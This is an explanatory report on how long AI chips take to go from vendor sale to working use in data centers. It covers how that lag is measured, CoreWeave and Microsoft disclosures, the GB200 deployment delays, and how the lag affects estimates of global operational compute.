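# Forecasting the lag between AI chip production and usable computing power, and how expert estimates of it are formed

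## What is the lag between making AI chips and using them?

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the large amount of parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. After the vendor sells a chip, somebody has to build it into a server, ship the server to a data center, connect it to power, cooling and a network, and test the whole assembly before the chip can be used. The deployment lag is the time from the sale, when the vendor books the revenue, to the day the chip is available for work.

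A lag of a few months between selling AI chips and running them can substantially change estimates of the world's working AI computing power. By the end of 2025, vendors had sold AI chips with the combined speed of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI computing, does not know exactly how much of that was running, but estimates it by using the sales total from three or six months earlier. A three-month lag gives a working total equivalent to about 16 million H100s, and a six-month lag gives about 12 million.

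The gap between those two answers, 4 million H100s' worth of computing power, is more than double the 1.7 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the same date. Three months can make that much difference because the industry is growing so fast. The total tripled during 2025, so by the end of the year most of what vendors had ever sold was less than a year old. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Recent quarters are larger still. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone at 2 million H100s' worth in the third quarter of 2026.

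Analysts would not need to assume a lag if they could count working chips directly, but nobody outside the industry can do that yet. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to keep a catalog of data centers. It estimates that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Analysts estimate the rest from chip sales and an assumed lag.

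### Chips, servers and the units for counting them

Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips make up most of the supply of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of them, joining the processor to its high-speed memory in a last stage called packaging. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

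A server is a computer with several AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Servers are mounted in racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's NVL72 rack fits 72 GPUs into a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work. A cluster is a set of servers connected by a fast network so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A data center is the building or group of buildings that houses the servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running.

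Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, which can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Because the unit is based on specifications, it can miss much of what matters in use. For example, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e also counts chips in a warehouse the same as chips in use.

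"Chips sold" is the cumulative total for which vendors have booked revenue. "Operational compute" is the part of that total that is installed, powered and available for work. The operational share is operational compute divided by chips sold, which is 80 percent in the one-quarter case above and 60 percent in the two-quarter case. Effective compute, the work that operational chips actually deliver, is smaller again because chips fail, sit idle or run inefficiently. This last loss is separate from the deployment lag. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a laboratory is "using" a chip if it has the chip available, even if the chip is idle at that moment.

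Data centers can also be measured by the electricity they use. IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and other building loads. It can be far enough below a facility's total power that comparing one site's IT power with another's total would be misleading. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists 206 megawatts of IT power in March 2026 and 288 megawatts for the whole facility. An H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, so a million of them need about 1.45 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other building loads.

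### Where the clock starts and where it stops

People who talk about "the lag" often mean different intervals, and they seldom mention it.

The lag can be measured from packaging, shipment or delivery to the cloud company, in order from earliest to latest. Packaging is the earliest sensible starting point because that is when a finished chip first exists. Some analysts forecast chip volumes from TSMC's packaging capacity, so they count chips before they are delivered. Epoch AI warns of this when it uses a Morgan Stanley forecast of Trainium production. It describes its own TPU figures as counts of chips made by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, while it bases its Nvidia figures on revenue.

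A chip vendor can book revenue long before a cloud company receives the chips. The vendor books revenue after delivering the hardware, but its customer may be a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which still has to assemble the server and sell it. This was the usual route for the H100: one 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI attributed only a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue to complete servers. So the 20 million total mixes starting points for the lag to some degree. It is meant to count chips delivered and ready to install, but for some vendors it relies on evidence of production, and for Amazon on a statement that chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running.

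The end of the interval is no better settled. A server can be powered on but fail its tests, or pass them and be available but wait a week for its first job. A cloud company's accountants care about a later date, when a customer begins to pay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, once disclosed an installation time of about three months, measured from delivery to "monetization". That figure excluded any time at the server maker and included any wait for billing. Observers using satellite images rely on different signs. In March 2026 Epoch AI noted that two more buildings at Abilene looked complete but were not fully operational, with fewer cars beside them than beside the two buildings already operating.

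A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. TSMC packages a chip on January 6. The chip ships on January 20 and reaches a server maker on January 27, when the vendor books the revenue. The finished server arrives at a cloud company on March 10. Technicians power it up on March 31, it passes its acceptance tests on April 21, it runs a first job on April 28, and customer billing starts on May 1. The table gives the number of days from each start to each end.

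| Clock starts | Powered on | Accepted and available | First job | Earning revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip packaged | 84 | 105 | 112 | 115 |
| Chip shipped | 70 | 91 | 98 | 101 |
| Vendor books revenue | 63 | 84 | 91 | 94 |
| Server reaches cloud company | 21 | 42 | 49 | 52 |

The same chip, with the same history, has sixteen different "lags", ranging from three weeks to more than sixteen weeks. Its deployment lag, as defined here, is 84 days, or close to one quarter. Someone who applied the cloud company's "six weeks" to the vendor's sales figures would assume half the true delay and count too many chips as working.

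Bookkeeping alone can change the measured lag. Suppose the vendor had assembled the same server itself and sold it directly to the cloud company, with every physical step on the same date. It would have booked the revenue on March 10, and the deployment lag would be 42 days. A change in how vendors sell can therefore shorten or lengthen the measured lag across the industry, and an analyst who sees only the revenue could not tell that this had happened.

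### Lag and lead time

News reports about data centers often give much longer periods, but most of these are lead times, which run from the decision to build or the placing of an order to completion. Epoch AI gives two examples. Abilene's developer planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts about two years after the start of construction, and xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis in 122 days, against an initial forecast of two years. Neither period measures how long a chip waited between sale and use.

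In a long project, many of the chips do not exist when work begins. Abilene's developer was already describing the project in its 2024 report. Epoch AI estimates that by May 2026 the site held 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which Nvidia first shipped in mid-2025. Those chips cannot have had a lag of two years, however long the lead time of the campus was.

If a building runs six months late and its owner postpones the chip purchase by six months, the lead time grows but the lag stays the same. If the chips arrive on the original date, they wait in storage, and both the lead time and the lag grow. A headline about a late data center is therefore weak evidence about the lag unless we know whether anyone had already bought the chips.

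### Who needs the figure

The most direct use of lag estimates is in working out how much computing power particular AI laboratories have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists researchers and policymakers among the intended readers of such figures. Google is a good example because it owns most of its chips and discloses little about where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Google had bought about 5 million H100e by the end of 2025. Assuming a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, it estimates that about 3.4 million of these were working, with a range from 2.6 to 4.6 million. Its estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a share of that working total, so any error in the assumed lag also affects the DeepMind estimate.

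Forecasters of AI progress also need to know the lag because it affects their estimates of how long the leading laboratories can keep adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. The laboratories have done this partly by taking a larger share of existing chips, which they cannot do forever. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two laboratories start with 20 percent of the working total and grow 33 percent faster than the world each year. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches some 80 percent within five, after which their growth depends on how fast the industry can make chips. Assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one cuts the working total from 16 million to 12 million, which raises the estimated share of any laboratory with a known number of chips by a third. Shares in the illustration grow by that much in a year, so with the longer lag, the date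 at which the laboratories can no longer outgrow the world comes a year sooner.

Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Chips that have been sold but are not yet running cannot relieve that kind of shortage.

The lag helps electricity planners estimate when new chips will add to demand, since chips in storage draw no power. An Nvidia GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and needs about 2,090 watts of IT power, so if the disputed 4 million H100e were all GB200s, they would add about 3.3 gigawatts before cooling. For comparison, Epoch AI puts New York City's peak demand at 11 gigawatts. Planners would also have to account for average power use at AI data centers, which is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

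A good estimate of the lag would also help show whether the money spent on AI is producing anything. Ed Zitron, a commentator who regards the AI boom as a bubble, raised a related question in his 2026 essay *Where're All The AI Chips?* Some stock of unused chips is normal, and its expected size depends on the lag. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $111 billion over the three fiscal quarters to October 2025, or about $37 billion a quarter, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. With a lag of one quarter, roughly $37 billion worth of these products would normally be sold but not yet in use at any time. A stock worth three or more quarters of sales would mean that the lags Epoch AI assumes are too short, and that the world has a good deal less working compute than its estimates imply.

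## Where does the time go between the chip factory and a working cluster?

Epoch AI names building servers and installing them in data centers as the two main sources of deployment lag, but adds that detailed evidence on how long they take is lacking. The lag starts when a chip is sold, so the several steps before the sale don't count toward it. Problems at the data center therefore lengthen the lag, but problems in the chip factory only delay the sale.

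The steps are easiest to see by following one product, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which is a rack with 72 B300 chips. The B300 is an upgraded Blackwell chip, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up about two-thirds of Blackwell sales by autumn 2025.

### Making and testing the chip

TSMC builds the circuits of many processors, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. It then cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies, and removes the faulty ones.

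Packaging joins the good dies to their memory. A Blackwell package holds two large compute dies with stacks of high-speed memory beside them, all mounted on a base that carries signals between them. For earlier chips, TSMC made this base from a single slab of silicon, a method called CoWoS-S. Silicon is brittle, and a thin slab is harder to handle the larger it is. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, explain that Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use the successor method, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges sit inside a base made of organic material. TSMC has to position these bridges very precisely, especially those linking the two compute dies. The materials also expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package.

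Manufacturers then test the finished package again. A fault at this stage is expensive because one bad part can spoil the good dies and memory packaged with it.

None of this counts toward the deployment lag, however long it takes, because the vendor has not sold anything yet.

### Building the rack and booking the sale

A server maker next mounts the packages on circuit boards. In the GB200 rack, the GB300's predecessor, each board carries two GPUs and one Nvidia CPU, and two boards make up a tray, so a rack of 72 GPUs needs 18 trays. The rack also needs trays of network switches that let all 72 GPUs exchange data directly, power supplies, and pipes for liquid coolant. Based on Epoch AI's figure of 1,944 watts of server power per GPU, a complete GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts.

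A single missing part can stall assembly. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that some components had been in acutely short supply for the past six to nine months. He was talking about prices, but such shortages could also leave GPUs sitting at a server maker until the missing parts arrive. Epoch AI does not give a separate time for assembly or for shipping the finished rack.

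Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all book revenue on delivery, so a sale can be recorded before or after the servers are assembled. If the buyer is a server maker receiving GPUs or boards, the deployment lag includes assembly, factory tests, shipping and installation. Most of that work is already finished when Nvidia sells an assembled rack directly to a cloud company.

Both routes are used for Blackwell, but the split is uncertain. Epoch AI notes only that server makers sell some GB200 systems and that hyperscalers assemble others themselves. The table compares the routes for the main vendors.

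| Chip | Event that counts as the sale | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU, through a server maker | Nvidia delivers GPUs or boards to the server maker | Server and rack assembly, shipping, installation |
| Nvidia GPU, in a complete system | Nvidia delivers the system to the cloud company | Installation |
| AMD GPU | AMD delivers to a server maker or cloud company | Depends on the customer, as with Nvidia |
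| Google TPU | Broadcom delivers chips to Google | Server and rack assembly, installation |
| Amazon Trainium | None comparable, since Amazon makes the chip for its own use | Depends on where Amazon counts its chips |

Vendors' financial quarters also end on different dates. Broadcom's fourth quarter of 2025 ended on November 2, and Nvidia's fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in late January, about twelve weeks later. Adding the two "fourth quarters" together would combine sales from periods almost a quarter apart, an error as large as the lag many analysts assume. Epoch AI avoids this by spreading each company's sales over calendar quarters.

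### Installing the rack and handing it over

At the data center, technicians roll the rack into place and connect it to power, coolant and the network. Intrator described five phases of a build-out: power, cooling, networking, servers and the software that assigns work to them. He praised the company's "dock-to-live times" but gave no figure for any phase.

Cooling causes much of the trouble. Patel and colleagues write that most data centers were designed for racks that draw 12 to 20 kilowatts, while a GB200 rack draws about 125. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so coolant has to flow through the servers. Jonathan Goldberg, a consultant to chip companies, wrote in a TechSpot commentary that liquid cooling had become the leading cause of data center failures, partly because too few people knew how to install it. He also heard constant complaints from installers about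 unfamiliar GPUs, bugs in Nvidia's low-level software and its difficult networking equipment. Goldberg based his account on conversations and did not measure installation times.

A rack can pass all its own tests and still not be ready for a large training job, because the job also depends on the network between racks. Such a job runs on thousands of chips at once and repeatedly waits for the slowest of them, so one bad cable can hold up many working GPUs.

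Commissioning is meant to catch such faults before customers do. Engineers run the chips at full load, watch temperatures and coolant pressure, and replace whatever fails. They then run jobs across many racks to test the network. Customers get access once the cluster meets the agreed standard, though they may not get every chip in it. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia recommends holding at least one tray per rack in reserve for maintenance, which would leave at most 68 of the 72 GPUs for regular work.

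The only published time for installing a single system is five to seven working days for a GB200, with frequent crashes. The source is weak: TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen GB300 AI server mass production might not happen until 2026*, which passed on a report from the Taiwanese newspaper Ctee early in 2025. Even if that is right, it covers a small part of the wait, because a cloud company has to install hundreds of racks, connect them and test them together before it can hand over a large cluster.

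### What CoreWeave has disclosed

CoreWeave is the most useful source on installation times because it has described them to investors more than once. It measured them from different starting points, so the figures are not directly comparable.

CoreWeave probably published the best known of these estimates around its first earnings call as a public company, in May 2025. Epoch AI quotes it as three months from delivery to revenue. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), the chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, pointed investors to an extra slide illustrating the company's "contract mechanics", and the figure may come from that slide. If so, it may describe a simplified typical contract rather than an average over real installations.

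Agrawal also said on that call that fewer days now passed between paying a vendor and putting the equipment into service. He attributed this to better payment terms, which means CoreWeave was paying later and may not have been installing equipment any faster.

Epoch AI reports that by late 2025 CoreWeave had cut its deployment time to "within weeks". The phrase could mean anything from two weeks to ten, and could describe the company's best sites or its typical ones. It cannot have been true of all its hardware. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, Agrawal said the value of infrastructure not yet in service had grown by $2.8 billion in a quarter, to $6.9 billion, because one developer was late with a building.

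Agrawal gave the clearest statement in May 2026, when he told analysts that CoreWeave takes one to two months on average to fit out a powered shell after receiving it, and that the site is typically earning revenue by the third month. These times are measured from when CoreWeave receives the building, so servers that arrive a few weeks later wait less than the figures suggest, and servers that were in storage because the building was late wait longer.

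CoreWeave may well have become faster, but a change in wording and starting point could account for much of the apparent gain from "three months" to "within weeks". One to two months of fitting out can also be described as "weeks", and revenue by the third month is close to what the company disclosed in 2025.

It is also unclear how far the figures apply to other companies. CoreWeave is a specialist that markets itself on speed, and in May 2026 it had just passed 1 gigawatt of active power. Even if GB200s used all of that power, they would amount to about 1.2 million H100e, or at most about a tenth of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers, which own far more chips, may be slower or faster. For chips that reach CoreWeave through server makers, assembly and shipping come before the three months from delivery to revenue, so the deployment lag could exceed one quarter.

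### The GB200 delays

Nvidia's GB200 had problems at the packaging plant in 2024 and in data centers in 2025. Only the data center problems lengthened the deployment lag.

In August 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that Blackwell was having major problems reaching high-volume production, and that Nvidia would miss its targets for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. They traced the shortfall to the new packaging method and to Nvidia's own design. They also passed on rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the silicon bridges between the compute dies and the top few layers of wiring on the dies themselves, which they called a primary cause of a delay of several months.

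TSMC also lacked capacity. Nvidia had been aiming for more than a million chips a quarter, but TSMC was still building a new plant for CoWoS-L and converting lines used for the older method. Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to make supply uneven. Nvidia reserved most of the packages for its large racks and planned to sell more of its previous generation, Hopper, to make up part of the shortfall.

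The redesign reduced the supply of working compute without adding to the lag. An analyst who started from Nvidia's revenue would have counted chips correctly, because Nvidia could not book revenue for chips that did not yet exist, but one who started from TSMC's planned packaging capacity would have included chips that nobody had made.

Blackwell reached customers at the end of 2024. Nvidia took in $11 billion from it in the quarter ending January 2025, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is roughly 300,000 chips, enough for about 4,000 racks.

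Epoch AI writes that overheating reportedly delayed many GB200 deployments for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received the servers. Nvidia had already booked the revenue, so each week of repairs added a week to the lag. Epoch AI concludes that an unusually small share of the chips sold was running in the first half of 2025, though it does not estimate the share.

Patel and colleagues had already listed overheating, leaking coolant connectors and faults in power delivery in August 2024. They judged most of these problems minor. These faults did little to explain the shortage of chips, but they became serious once there were thousands of racks to install. This fits TweakTown's account that so many systems were defective that customers were drawn into testing them themselves.

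Suppose a chip sold in mid-December 2024 would normally have started running in mid-March. Three months of repairs would delay that to mid-June, doubling the lag from one quarter to two. In April, an analyst who assumed the usual one-quarter lag would count the chip as running while it was still under repair.

Some companies made progress despite the trouble. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it had been the first to offer GB200 racks for general use, and that they had begun to bring in revenue in the first quarter. Nvidia said that by April hyperscalers were deploying nearly 1,000 of the racks a week, or about 72,000 GPUs. That pace is hard to reconcile with months of delay unless the worst was over by then, or Nvidia was counting racks that had arrived but were not yet working as "deploying". The second explanation is at least as likely, because a chip vendor knows much better how many racks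 it has shipped than how many are in use.

### GB300 and Vera Rubin

The GB300 had a much easier start than the GB200. Nvidia began shipping the B300 in mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up perhaps half of Blackwell sales in the quarter to July. CoreWeave said it was first to market with GB300 systems in the third quarter of 2025. TweakTown's report had predicted that mass production would slip into 2026 and that large customers would go back to older designs. As of September 2026, Epoch AI knew of no problem comparable to the GB200's overheating in the GB300 or other current chips.

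Much of the difference probably comes from experience. The GB200 combined a new packaging method with a rack that used several times the power most data centers could supply to a single rack. The GB300 has a different processor die and more memory, but it comes in the same 72-GPU format. By the time it arrived, suppliers and installers had spent months learning how to cool such a rack.

The rollout of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will show whether that experience carries over. CoreWeave signed its first Vera Rubin contracts in the first quarter of 2026 and expected most of that quarter's new commitments to count toward its 2027 targets. That interval starts when a contract is signed rather than when the chips are made, so it doesn't measure the deployment lag. If the new racks can use much the same power and cooling equipment, the GB300's lag is probably the better guide to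 Rubin's. The more that equipment has to change, the more weight the GB200's lag deserves.

AMD faces a version of this problem with each large customer. Goldberg describes how a chip company without its own server designs has to work with an outside manufacturer on a different server for every hyperscaler. In his hypothetical example, the customer's security chip triggers an obscure fault in the new processor, the networking parts perform badly and the software versions do not match, so the system enters production only "after months of work". AMD bought the server company ZT Systems for about $5 billion, which Goldberg argues could in theory remove most of these problems. Nvidia has long had engineers who design complete systems, but its GB200 still ran into trouble.

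### How Google's and Amazon's chips differ

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, and Broadcom handles the detailed physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the chips to Google. Google therefore both buys and operates the chips, with no independent server maker buying and reselling them in between. The lag counted from Broadcom's sale still includes the time needed to build servers, because Broadcom delivers only chips. Epoch AI warns that its sales model cannot account for any delay before Google starts using them.

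Google's announcements provide little of that missing information. Epoch AI believes that substantial production of the TPU v5e began several months before Google offered a preview to cloud customers in August 2023. Google could have been using the chips internally during those months, so the preview shows only that the first of them were probably running by August.

Epoch AI understands that the production line for a given class of TPU switches from one generation to the next with little overlap, whereas Nvidia sells old and new chips together for several quarters. When Blackwell was late, Nvidia could keep selling Hopper, but a similar problem with a new TPU would affect nearly all of Google's new supply in that class unless Google restarted the old line. Google and Broadcom have also decided to sell TPUs directly to Anthropic and to cloud companies other than Google. More companies will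 handle those chips, so their lag may differ from that of the TPUs Google keeps.

Amazon designs its Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with Marvell and Alchip as outside design partners, and installs them in its own data centers, so there are no chip sales to track as there are for Nvidia. Analysts have to rely on what Amazon discloses, chiefly its February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI uses this figure as its best estimate for the end of 2025, although Amazon announced it five weeks later. The figure would be too high for December if it included chips that landed in January. It would be too low if "landed" meant "running", because it would then leave out chips delivered but not yet installed. Epoch AI suggests that the two effects together might add an error of about 10 percent.

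Estimates of Amazon's chip deliveries and of the chips online in its data centers are useful for judging its total, but they are too rough to measure a lag of a few months. Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million Trainium2 chips were online at the end of 2025 at two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi. That is over 70 percent of the 1.4 million delivered, and chips running elsewhere would raise the share, which suggests a short lag. But Epoch AI's rough timeline has Amazon receiving about 750,000 of the chips by the middle of 2025, and its data center estimates have about 750,000 already online at those two sites by then. Taken literally, these figures mean that every chip went to work the moment it arrived and none went to any other site.

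### Why packaging counts run ahead of deliveries

Analysts who forecast from TSMC's packaging capacity calculate how many chips each designer's share can produce. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year.

A chip counted at this stage still has to pass its final tests and reach a customer. When output is growing fast, more chips are packaged each month than delivered, whereas in a steady market the two numbers would be close. If output grows 2.5 times a year, as You estimates for the computing power sold each quarter, counting chips one month earlier raises a quarter's total by about 8 percent, and two months earlier by about 16 percent. An analyst who counts chips at this stage but applies a lag measured from the vendor's revenue will overestimate how many are working at a given time.

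Chips can sit in stock before they are sold, so a company's sales in a given year can be lower or higher than its production. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, is unusual in publishing both figures. Its 2025 report lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, a difference of about 8 percent of production. The growth rates in the same report imply that in 2024 it sold about 39,000 units and produced about 25,000, drawing on stock from earlier years. These totals include small chips for devices outside data centers, and Cambricon is far smaller than Nvidia, so the percentages do not apply to the industry as a whole.

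The gap between packaging and delivery can also be too small to detect. Epoch AI puts Trainium2 deliveries in 2024 at about 300,000, and adding Morgan Stanley's 1.1 million for 2025 gives 1.4 million, which matches the number Amazon later said had landed. All three figures are rounded or estimated, so a gap of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed.

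## What happens when chips arrive before buildings and power are ready?

A chip can start work only after its server has arrived and there is a powered shell to put it in. If one is late, the other waits. This gives a simple rule:

*start date = the later of the servers' arrival and the powered shell's completion + installation time*

The deployment lag is the time from the sale to the servers' arrival, plus any wait for the building to be ready, plus the installation time. CoreWeave's figure of one to two months for fitting out a powered shell doesn't include the wait for the building.

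Two hypothetical orders differ only in the building that will house the servers. In both, the servers arrive six weeks after the vendor books the revenue, and installation takes another six weeks.

| | Late chips | Late building |
|---|---|---|
| Powered shell ready | February 2 | October 5 |
| Vendor books revenue | April 6 | April 6 |
| Servers arrive | May 18 | May 18 |
| Chips available for work | June 29 | November 16 |
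| Deployment lag | 12 weeks | 32 weeks |

When the chips arrive late, the building stands empty for fifteen weeks, but the chips spend no time in storage. If the building is late instead, perhaps because the utility was slow to connect it, the chips are stored for twenty weeks. The lag is then nearly three times as long, even though the technicians work at the same speed.

Halving the installation time would save three weeks in either case, which is a quarter of the lag when the chips are late but less than a tenth when the building is late. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that it had cut "dock-to-live times" for new GPUs by nearly half in its largest regions over the past year. That suggests faster installation, but the figure may not include time the chips spent in a warehouse before they reached the dock.

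Some chips would have to wait even with good planning. If a company schedules its servers and its building for the same day, and each is equally likely to be on time or two months late, independently of the other, the servers will wait two months in one case out of four. The average wait is then half a month. A hyperscaler with dozens of such projects would therefore nearly always have some chips in storage.

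Large companies can shorten the wait by sending servers to another site. Microsoft added 88 data centers in the year to June 2026, so it may have room elsewhere for servers meant for a late building. A company with a single campus can't do this, and even a large company may be unable to if its new racks need liquid cooling that its other buildings lack.

Buyers generally prefer to have the building ready before the chips arrive, because chips cost more and lose value sooner. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that the company can "late bind" some of its more expensive components, meaning it commits to them last. This works well when chips are available at short notice, but when they are scarce, a buyer may have to order long before it knows when the building will be ready and take the chips when its turn comes.

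### Microsoft's uninstalled chips

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the best-known account of this problem. The host of the BG2 podcast had asked about the Nvidia chief executive's claim that there was no chance of a surplus of computing power in the next two to three years. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, Nadella replied that the biggest issue was power, and the ability to finish buildings near it fast enough. Otherwise, he said, you may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

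Nadella's sentence is conditional, but Techzine reports it as a fact about Microsoft's stock of chips. Techzine is probably right, since Nadella was describing an issue "we are now having".

Nadella's statement is good evidence that at least one very large buyer had chips waiting for buildings, because he was in a position to know and executives seldom volunteer that they have bought equipment they cannot use. But he did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long. His remark is consistent with 10,000 idle Blackwell chips or with half a million. Vendors had sold about 16 million H100e worldwide by then, so the lower figure would be less than 0.2 percent of that total and the higher one about 8 percent.

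On Microsoft's earnings call that October, Hood said that demand exceeded supply and that the company was buying GPUs and other short-lived equipment to match the length of its contracts (CRN, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). If so, many of the waiting chips probably had customers already rather than being surplus, and each week in storage cost Microsoft revenue.

### What limited the hyperscalers in 2026

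By spring 2026 the shortage had moved, at least partly, from buildings to chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes power as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and chip production as the tightest in 2026. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the bottleneck moves back and forth and that "right now, again, it's chips." C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, also said the limit was his company's wafer supply rather than power. TSMC's production lines for the most advanced AI chips ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100 percent from late that year.

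A chip shortage should shorten the deployment lag. If most sites have a building ready before their chips arrive, the lag shrinks toward the time needed for assembly, shipping and installation. Chips can still arrive too early at individual sites, since a company that is short of chips in Texas may have a building behind schedule in Ohio.

Google and Meta both seem to have been short of hardware in early 2026. CNAS cites reports that Google could not produce enough AI chips to meet its targets for the year because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity. Meta planned to use some older data centers for longer because it could not buy new servers fast enough.

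Amazon's statements are harder to interpret. In July it raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment) from $200 billion to $220 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the reason was the higher cost of memory, though memory can be expensive without delaying a project. According to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, chief executive Andy Jassy said that even the higher budget would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reports that Amazon has also sold a good part of its capacity for 2028. But "capacity" covers chips, buildings and power, so these statements don't show which of them is in short supply.

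Amazon also says it earns money from new capacity as fast as it installs it. This suggests few of its chips sit idle after installation, but the claim doesn't cover any chips still waiting to be installed.

Microsoft's results for the quarter to September 2026 again suggest that buildings are the constraint. The company spent $45.2 billion on capital expenditure, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Hood attributed the lower spending to delays in capacity that Microsoft had expected from other companies (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She forecast about $170 billion for the whole calendar year, down from about $175 billion in July, so Microsoft apparently does not expect to make up the whole shortfall by December.

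It is unclear what was late. If it was leased buildings, some of Microsoft's own chips may have been waiting for them. If it was finished clusters rented from companies such as CoreWeave, any waiting chips belonged to someone else.

The Next Web's *Nadella won't call it a bubble* cites a July Business Insider report that Microsoft was serving its own AI products before its cloud customers and was considering renting capacity from Amazon and Google. A company that short of working compute will plug in every chip it can, so if Microsoft had a large stock of unused chips in 2026, the likely cause was a lack of places to put them rather than weak demand.

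### Can strong chip sales rule out a backlog?

No hyperscaler has published a count of its uninstalled chips, so Epoch AI uses chip sales to infer whether there is a large backlog. It reasons that companies that cannot install the chips they have will eventually buy fewer, so if Nvidia reports healthy growth, the industry probably did not have a severe backlog in the recent past. Epoch AI acknowledges that buyers may temporarily stockpile chips they cannot install to secure future supply, but it expects this to become irrational or unaffordable eventually.

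CNAS plausibly argues that a company that expects to run short of power will invest less in chips, so orders may fall even before chips pile up.

Revenue is also a better signal than orders, because customers can order more than they need and cancel the excess before delivery. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers double-booked to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers that expanded in response ended up with too much capacity. Once Nvidia has booked revenue, a buyer has taken the chips, though that buyer may be a server maker rather than a cloud company.

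One problem for the argument is that a backlog of chips can last for months and clear before it visibly reduces sales. The GB200's faults reportedly held up many chips in early 2025, yet Nvidia sold $111 billion of AI computing products in the three fiscal quarters to October.

Sales are also a poor guide to buyers' difficulties when vendors cannot meet demand. Wei said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what TSMC could produce. If a company without a building gives up its place in the queue, another company takes the chips and the vendor's revenue stays the same. This doesn't distort the estimate of working compute if the new buyer has room for the chips. But the estimate will be too high if companies without room keep their places, which they have good reason to do in a shortage, because a buyer that turns down its allocation may wait a long time for another.

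Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 percent that year, which shows that working compute was scarce. The increase does not show whether the industry was short of chips or had plenty of chips waiting for buildings, because working compute would be scarce in either case.

### How long could stockpiling hide a backlog?

A rough calculation suggests that a backlog could grow for a year or two while vendors report uninterrupted sales growth. Suppose the computing power sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as You estimates, while the supply of powered shells limits the growth of installations to a factor of 2 a year from the same starting level. The backlog would equal about five weeks of current sales after one year. After two years it would equal about fourteen weeks, roughly enough to turn a lag of one quarter into a lag of two.

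Whether buyers would accept such a delay depends on what it costs them. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 survey that put the rental price of a GB200 at $3.30 an hour. At that price, six months in storage would cost the owner about $14,000 in rent, or at least a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's price. The owner can earn some of that rent later, since a stored chip does not wear out, but how much depends on what the chip can still earn once newer ones are on the market. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. A buyer who expected that to continue would be less worried about waiting.

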